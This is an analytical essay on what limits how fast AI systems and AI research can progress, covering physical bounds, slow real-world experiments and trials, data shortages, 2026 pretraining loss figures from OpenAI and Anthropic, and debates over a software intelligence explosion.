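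Takahashi and Hayashi compared two language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Training the larger one took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules, and it could compress a billion tokens of text into about 450 million fewer bits, a gain of 0.1 bits per joule. This figure depends on how much text is compressed, but no reasonable amount brings it near 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering, not to thermodynamics.

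The physical bounds rule out a machine that keeps learning in a fixed memory without using energy, and one that computes infinitely fast with finite energy. They don't explain why learning is slow today, since a 1,000-watt chip operating at Landauer's limit could acquire 10¹³ bits in 30 trillionths of a second. In practice, data centres' limited power does hold back training, but chips that use less energy per operation can do more computing with the same supply.

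The speed of light is a much closer limit. Light takes a microsecond to cross 300 metres. If each of the 400 successive multiplications in a training step had to wait for a signal to cross a data centre that wide, the step would take at least 0.4 milliseconds, which is still a ninth of the 3.6 milliseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated for existing hardware. Engineers can shorten the distance by packing the chips closer together, but then they have to remove the same heat from a smaller space.

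## When learning has to wait for the world

A plant breeder who crosses two apple varieties has to wait several years to find out how the seedlings' fruit tastes. Faster computers can help analyse the harvest, but they don't make the trees grow faster. In the formula from the first section, this delay is the time to get one example.

Several writers have argued that such delays will hold back even a superhuman AI, though they disagree about where the delays come from and how much they matter.

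### Where the delay comes from

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that the need for experiments limits how fast any intelligence can learn. His 2008 blog essay *Thinkism* takes its title from his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering people who imagined that a superhuman AI would work out how proteins fold within hours, order custom-made proteins by email and have working nanotechnology within days. Kelly replied that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything published so far, because the data don't exist yet. Collecting them is slow, since most experiments on living things take "calendar time" while a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. His argument holds only if the missing facts can't be deduced from known ones.

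The protein example now supports both sides. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. In the essay, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet treats a mind as one part of a system that also includes a body, tools, other people and a civilization. He wrote that improving the brain alone works no better than speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. In *Scientific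 Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from AI Podcast Clips, he said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He assumes that people are now limited by their surroundings rather than their brainpower.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 work on batch sizes and now runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science a great deal. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

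- the speed of the outside world
- a lack of data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. This forecast depends on two premises: some experiments have to follow one another, which sets a minimum time, and most major discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems can work on many at once.

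The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the longest delay comes after invention. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products people build with it and from the spread of those products. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the last stage "depends on the rate at which human behavior can change". Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan also notes that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful, so developers learn some lessons only as fast as customers start using the product.

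Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way.

### How much experience is enough?

Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience, but he saw no reason to think it needs a lot. Chollet had asked whether a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't matter if an AI took three days to learn this. Readers of OMN's essay had made much the same objection to the idea of a minimum number of steps.

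Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but run their experiments on computers that haven't sped up, and guessed that their progress might become 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if waiting for computers took up less than 2% of the researchers' time before they sped up. The real share is probably much higher, so the guess depends on the researchers switching to smaller, quicker experiments, as he expected. He thought that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would probably speed up their progress at most fivefold.

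The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its conclusion. Even people of average ability would make discoveries faster if there were more of them and they thought more quickly. Amodei's example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea is gene editing with CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. Hindsight makes this example look stronger than it is, because many other oddities of bacteria never became useful tools.

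### Knowledge that took many lifetimes

People are clever partly because they inherit what others have found out. *Limits to Learning* bases this argument on *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A child can count to a hundred after a few years, but would probably never have invented counting alone. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived, because the explorers didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. They had brains as good as anyone's, but lacked the knowledge that many generations had gathered by trying things and copying whatever worked.

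The essay goes too far in calling the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees "small to none". It attributes human success to an inborn drive to imitate, but the ability to learn a language by listening to it is already a large difference in how a brain learns.

Copying knowledge can be much faster for a machine than discovering it. In pretraining, a language model absorbs in months what people took thousands of years to find out and write down. The slow growth of culture therefore doesn't hold back a learner that is still catching up. It starts to matter once the learner has nothing left to copy and has to try new things, most of which fail.

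Machines might still accumulate knowledge faster than people do. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn child has to start from scratch, while developers can copy a trained system. He also cites an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had discussed their moves, which suggests that human brains combine poorly. Machines could avoid much of the delay from teaching and talking, but they would still have to wait for the results of physical tests, such as whether an igloo stays up.

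### Games and proofs

*Limits to Learning* treats the game of Go as an exception. The program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed centuries of human play in three days. It could learn this quickly because playing against itself gave it almost unlimited data.

Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Five thousand of Google's AI chips generated the games, and 64 newer ones adjusted the network. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program.

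Two people who took an hour over each game would need about 5,000 years to play as many games as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero was nearly five million times faster. Each chip finished a game about every four seconds, roughly a thousand times faster than the two people, and running 5,000 chips at once accounts for the rest. The games could be played entirely on computers because a simulated game of chess is still a real one.

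Experience also made AlphaZero economical. In its match against Stockfish it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, and it won.

Mathematics needs no outside events either, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a computer checked its proofs. AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem, far longer than the contestants had, but it spent that time computing, which faster hardware can shorten. AI systems have since solved open problems too. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, Peter Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that AI is "still circling the parking lot".

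### Robots that practise in simulation

In 2018, OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a block until it matched a target position. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* describes how the hand's controller, a neural network, practiced only in a simulator. Running the simulator on 6,144 processor cores gave the controller about 100 years of practice in 50 hours.

That is about 17,500 times faster than real time. But each core simulated a hand only about three times faster than real time, so nearly all the speedup came from simulating many hands at once.

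In simulation, the controller reached 43 targets in a row on average, out of a maximum of 50, but with the real hand it managed only 19. The researchers had varied the simulated friction, the size and weight of the block, the delays in the motors and much else, so that the controller couldn't rely on any one set of physical details. A controller that had practised without this variety averaged only about one target with the real hand.

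The variety increased the simulated practice needed from about three years to 100. OpenAI's researchers didn't know exactly how the real hand behaved, so they used about 30 times more computing to prepare the controller for many possible hands. Faster hardware reduces the time it takes to compensate for this kind of ignorance.

Simulators have improved since then. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA used a single graphics chip to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on uneven ground in 20 minutes, and the real robot could then walk too. Walking and turning a block both depend mostly on hard objects touching each other, which engineers can simulate fairly well. Cloth, food and people are much harder to simulate.

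Kelly had foreseen that scientists would simulate cells and speed up the simulations, but he pointed out that they would still have to test the simulations against real cells, at the real cells' pace. OpenAI could find out within minutes whether its simulated practice worked on the real hand, but a single such check for a drug against ageing could take decades.

### A trial with five years of follow-up

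Suppose 10% of patients with a certain heart condition die within five years, and a new drug might reduce this to 8%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 8,600 patients, half of them taking the drug, to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Say it takes six months to get permission, 18 months to recruit the patients and six months to analyse the results. If the researchers follow everyone for five years after the last patient joins, the trial takes seven and a half years. If an AI made the permission, recruitment and analysis instant, the trial would still take five years.

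Over those five years, the patients together live through about 43,000 years, so the trial gathers experience 8,600 times faster than a single patient could. That is about half the rate of OpenAI's simulator. The trial still takes five years, because no patient can live through them any faster.

Enrolling more patients can shorten the trial. If the drug works from the first day and deaths are spread evenly over time, a trial with about 46,000 patients could detect the same effect after one year. But it would end too early to detect a side effect that starts in the third year.

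A better drug would help even more. If it halved the number of deaths, the original 8,600 patients would be enough to show this in about nine months. As with the bent coin, a larger difference takes less evidence to detect. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Pfizer and BioNTech's first Covid vaccine trial had about 43,000 participants, but 170 infections were enough for a clear result because 162 of them were in the placebo group. The final result on how well the vaccine worked came in less than four months.

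Better reasoning can shorten a trial by finding a drug with a stronger effect, but it can't shorten a study of what happens decades later. In the 1960s, the Perry Preschool study in Michigan offered preschool to about half of 123 poor children and followed both groups into middle age. Enrolling more children would not have shown in 1970 what the participants would earn at 40.

Researchers often look for early signs of such outcomes. In the Perry study, the obvious early sign, IQ, was misleading. The children who had gone to preschool soon lost their advantage in IQ tests, but as adults they earned more and were arrested less often. Amodei hopes for reliable early measures of ageing, which would let scientists test drugs without waiting for people to grow old. But researchers would first have to check that those measures predicted how people aged.

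### A thousand people with cameras

A learner may also need data from ordinary work, which computers can't generate well and people have mostly not recorded. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) asks how much this would delay AI. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It distinguishes three types of shortage:

- **Quantity:** too little data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles.
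- **Quality:** too few examples of the same skills done better, such as experts' solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
- **Coverage:** no data on some skills at all, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to hold back AI systems that improve AI software, because better software means getting the same abilities from less data. Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers now pay experts for good examples, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself. Coverage also gets worse as AI research advances. Today's models have learned a lot about the transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because people have written so much about it. There would be no textbooks or collections of working code for a technique that an AI invented last week.

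Forethought expects these shortages to slow progress but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. It also argues that progress could still accelerate, because each new generation of AI would face about the same proportional slowdown. For example, if three successive improvements each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months instead of 12, 6 and 3.

This works for a handicap that multiplies the time each step takes, but a fixed wait has a different effect. If each improvement also needs four months of new data from the real world, the three steps take 16, 10 and 7 months, and no later step can take less than four months. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger for research inside a data centre than for work that depends on outside events.

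Forethought proposes teaching AI real-world jobs by having 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear head cameras. Four months of recording would provide about 300 years of experience in each occupation. That would be enough only if AI could by then learn from as few examples as people do. Forethought thinks this is likely but admits that it is unclear how much progress language models have made towards it.

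A learning method developed on computer tasks might not work outside them, but Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Human brains likewise evolved without any need for string theory, but some people have learned it.

The recordings would be more useful for some jobs than others. Filming a thousand maize farmers in Iowa from March to June, for example, would capture the planting but not the harvest. Companies may also refuse to share what their employees know. Forethought suggests training a separate AI for each company, so that the company's competitors don't benefit. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to do most work within a year of a rapid improvement in AI software.

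### A world too big to simulate

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think AI should learn continuously from its own experience. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

Their reason is the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulator. A computer is a small part of the world, so any simulation it runs has to leave most of the world out. A learner can only approximate the world, and it has to keep updating its approximation as conditions change. *The World Is Bigger!* describes a mathematical version of the problem, in which being part of the world constrains a learner no matter how much capacity it has. On this view, better chips allow a better approximation,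 but the learner will always need new experience.

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge.

The hypothesis is convincing as a claim about the whole world, but most tasks depend on only a small part of it. OpenAI's simulator left out nearly everything, including the weather and most of the room, and the real hand could still turn the block. A simulation fails when it leaves out something that affects the result, which happens often in medicine because a drug can act on parts of the body that nobody thought to include. Some knowledge also goes out of date, such as which flu strain is spreading or what customers want to buy. A learner can update it only as events happen, although thousands of machines could collect the new information at once and share it.

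### Ideas waiting for tests

Some scientists say AI has already moved the main delay in their work to testing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data. While 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about 25% said it had shrunk.

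Checking AI's work also takes time. According to Codreanu, 46% of people who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes testing AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users, and it asked for their impressions instead of measuring how much research they completed. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of its survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all of them were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and the scientists in the study used ChatGPT mostly for reading and writing.

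A longer backlog can even be useful. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, it will probably do better choosing them from 100 than from 20, provided someone can tell which are promising. But Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions, which could reduce this benefit.

A backlog doesn't prove that testing can't go faster, either. A laboratory with twice as many technicians and incubators could run twice as many tests at once, even if each took as long as before. Robots could do some of this work, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated research systems, told Hall that they can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments with animals are much harder to automate.

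## What has driven recent AI progress, and whether AI can speed it up

Most AI experiments run on computers, so AI researchers wait for outside events less than doctors do, and faster hardware ought to help them more than almost anyone else. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth were the main cause of progress, language models' ability to predict text should have improved at a fairly steady pace.

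Outsiders couldn't check this for the leading companies until November 2026, because they kept their models' losses secret. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to agree not to go below certain losses for now, which would be a limit set by people rather than nature.

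### A sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI measured each model's loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens.

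GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI has released, has a loss of 0.761 (47%), and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732 (48%).

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take more than five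 years at the earlier rate and nine months at the later one.

The flat part of the curve is as hard to explain by hardware growth as the steep part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. At fivefold a year, the industry's largest training runs grew about 80-fold in that time.

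### Why the loss fell faster

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining runs didn't follow the industry's trend and the company used much more compute in 2026. New hardware may have made this worthwhile. An older server connects eight H100 chips with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's GB200 racks connect 72 newer chips with more than 13 terabytes, enough for a model with several trillion parameters.

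Whether extra compute could explain the whole fall depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which is E in the Chinchilla formula. With the 2022 constants, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. If E were zero for OpenAI's code, cutting the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 would take only about 2.5 times as much compute. It would take 11 times as much if E were 0.5, and about 1,000 times as much if E were 0.7. These figures are only a rough guide because the constants come from other text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself lists the unknown minimum as a problem with using loss to set limits.

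OpenAI may also have found better methods, possibly with help from AI. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. Since he placed those advances in the future, he probably doesn't think they caused the fall in 2026.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw offers a less dramatic explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company fixed pretraining, it could use all the delayed improvements together, along with computing power it had not fully used. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again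 when the backlog runs out. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2018 work on batch sizes, replied to Pachocki by publishing the losses of Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. The loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and at a rate of about 0.043 a year from April to November.

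Anthropic's loss has been falling about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's seven times as fast. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare only the changes in pace. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic would probably have sped up more, because its researchers have strong models too. Something specific to OpenAI seems to have caused the difference, and a backlog would be consistent with this.

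Part of the acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, who estimated how little information reinforcement learning provides, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. The test set is small. It also contains only code, so a model can score better just by training on a larger share of code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, about doubling the number of possible tokens. Each token therefore tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If the figures don't correct for this, they hide some of the progress OpenAI made before 2026.

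Several of the explanations could be true together, because both AI assistants and a backlog would act through better methods. More data from OpenAI could still show how much each one contributed:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| More compute | Plotted against training compute, the losses of old and new models lie close to a single curve |
| Better methods | The methods of 2026 reach a lower loss than those of 2025 with the same compute |
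| AI-assisted research | New methods arrive faster as AI does more of the research, at several companies |
| Delayed work | Many of the methods date from 2024 and 2025, and the loss soon falls more slowly |

OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind each model. Raschka would still love to see the losses plotted against it.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan objects that loss ignores everything that happens after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. 机器之心 reports these figures:

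| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 scores 22 points higher. o3 also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 predicts code better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a prediction loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra's 27-point gain over o3 came with a large fall in loss.

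Reinforcement learning accounts for much of o3's lead, as Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes that came at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Those models had more reinforcement learning, but they also wrote out their reasoning and used more computation per answer. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

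Models that anyone can download have made similar progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open reasoning models with the same loss, ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%).

Bigger pretraining runs were therefore not the only source of progress, and for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025 they were probably a minor one. This is much weaker evidence about the role of hardware, because a model that practises on a huge number of problems and thinks at length about each one needs many chips. Reinforcement learning also provides so little information per hour of training that companies could hardly have relied on it without plenty of computing power.

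### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better methods and better data by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, web pages selected by a program trained to pick out useful ones.

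Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and text collections from different years. The models' losses weren't comparable because they were trained on different text, so Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 raised scores as much as using 12 times more compute. Better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more compute. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they should equal about 44 times more compute over six years, or 1.9 times more each year.

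A single H100 chip could do 10¹⁹ operations in less than three hours at full speed, and training a leading model takes millions of times as many. Patel and Han warn that the result may change with model size. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a very large one may do better with a larger, messier dataset. Strict selection also leaves less text, so the model has to train on the same text many times.

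Better recipes probably matter more for large models than the factor of 3.7 suggests. As networks and training runs grow, the adjustments can get out of control or the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. That makes it hard to divide the credit between research and hardware, because companies needed the new methods to use all their chips, and many of those methods would have been of little use without the chips.

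Even improving the data depends on computing. To learn which web pages are worth keeping, researchers train models on different selections, compare the results, and then use a program to filter billions of pages.

At fivefold growth a year, training compute would increase about 15,000-fold over the same six years, compared with a factor of 44 from better data and recipes. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that compute still contributed more to pretraining than better data and recipes combined. But most of the growth in compute came from using more chips for longer, not from faster chips.

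### Leading models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2018 work on batch sizes, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute his company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote the same in an article that day and added that many of them used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

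Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. At fivefold growth per year, that would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026, but most Claude models that year used less than a tenth as much. Patel and Han found that better recipes contributed only a small factor, but this doesn't contradict the Claude figures because they tested only published methods up to 2025.

"Most" does leave room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would be true even if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But Kaplan goes further than McCandlish and thinks a company might be able to stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run.

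McCandlish concluded that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His figure, that most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, is the best evidence so far against the idea that progress comes simply from larger training runs. But both he and Kaplan say compute is still essential to AI research. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

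The final training run can be a small part of the compute a company uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on experiments. If a company tests a thousand ideas to find the ten that let it train its next model with less compute, counting only the final run will make the progress look purely algorithmic, even though finding those ideas took a lot of compute.

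### Does an industry have a top speed?

There may be a limit to how quickly people can find better methods. The essay *What happens when you saturate the learning curve?* infers from the steadiness of Moore's law that whole industries, not just single learners, have a maximum learning speed.

For half a century, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, even as the chip industry grew enormously. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If extra researchers speed up learning, we might expect the doublings to have come faster.

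The steady rate of doubling fits two explanations. The industry may already have been learning as fast as it could, and the extra researchers made no difference. Or each doubling may have been harder than the last, and the industry kept up its pace only by hiring more people, as Bloom and his colleagues think. To find out, we would need to know what would have happened without the extra researchers.

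Chip makers also had reasons to keep to the schedule set by Moore's forecast. For years they published joint plans so that the makers of machines, chemicals and design software would be ready at the same time. A company that was ready a year early might have had to wait for its suppliers. A steady pace in such an industry can therefore come from the shared schedule rather than from a limit on how fast it could progress.

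A better test for a speed limit is whether an industry's pace ever jumps. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $9 million in mid-2007 to about $10,000 in mid-2011, as laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The cost fell more than 800-fold in four years, compared with the fourfold fall that Moore's law would have given. OpenAI's loss also began to fall seven times faster in 2026, whatever the reason. An industry can evidently learn at a steady pace for years and then speed up when it finds a new method, so a steady pace doesn't prove that it has reached a maximum.

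A weaker version of the claim seems right. Making a modern chip takes about three months, and engineers have to try out each new process to find its faults. Each round of improvement therefore takes a minimum amount of time, just as a plant breeder has to wait for an apple tree to grow. But that minimum comes from physical manufacturing. An AI researcher can test some ideas by training a small model in an afternoon, so the pace of the chip industry is a poor guide to the pace of AI software.

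### Better software on the same chips

Some researchers think AI could speed up its own development enormously even if nobody built another chip. If AI improved the software used to train and run AI, the same chips could run more or better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

Whether it would happen depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this:

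**r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs**

Efficiency here means how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. The inputs are the people and compute used in research. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time the inputs double.

If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research the same chips can do, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, with only twice as many researchers, so the next two take 12 and 24 months.

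Nobody outside the companies knows r well. If research inputs have grown about as fast as training compute, fivefold a year, then Patel and Han's efficiency gain of 1.9 times a year gives an r of about 0.4, though their figure comes from tiny models and public methods. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year, which would give an r of about 1.4. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, r = 1.

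Davidson's article discusses one reason to distrust high estimates: some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts models are only 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company discovers such a method and then keeps greatly increasing its compute, the method's benefit grows every year without further research. In a software explosion, the number of chips would stay nearly constant, so this extra benefit would disappear.

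He expects the correction to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which gives compute little time to grow. In another invented example, which covers a whole year, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 level of compute, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Using the lower figure reduces r by about a quarter, which would bring an estimate of 1.4 down to about 1.1.

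### Would experiments run short of chips?

The main dispute is about how much the need for experiments would limit AI's ability to speed up progress. Sceptics argue that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. By Amdahl's law, thinking faster would then help them very little.

Supporters reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments. They could choose the most promising ideas, stop a run as soon as it was clearly failing, and find mistakes in the code before wasting a week of computing. They could also run smaller tests. With 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments, a company can train 1,000 models on 10²⁴ FLOP each, or 100 million models of the size that Patel and Han used.

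Small tests help only if their results hold for large models. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, a researcher who tried the method at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a 10% gain and might drop it. If most important methods behave like this, companies will need many large experiments, which would hold back an explosion more than the bias in r.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got opposite results on whether researchers could make up for a lack of compute. Researchers could do so in the first model but not in the second, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading AI models. The answer seems to depend on how large an experiment has to be, which the companies know much better than anyone else.

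Data research may be easier to automate. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and seeing which model does best. This method requires a lot of computing power but little insight.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

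AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR studied Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

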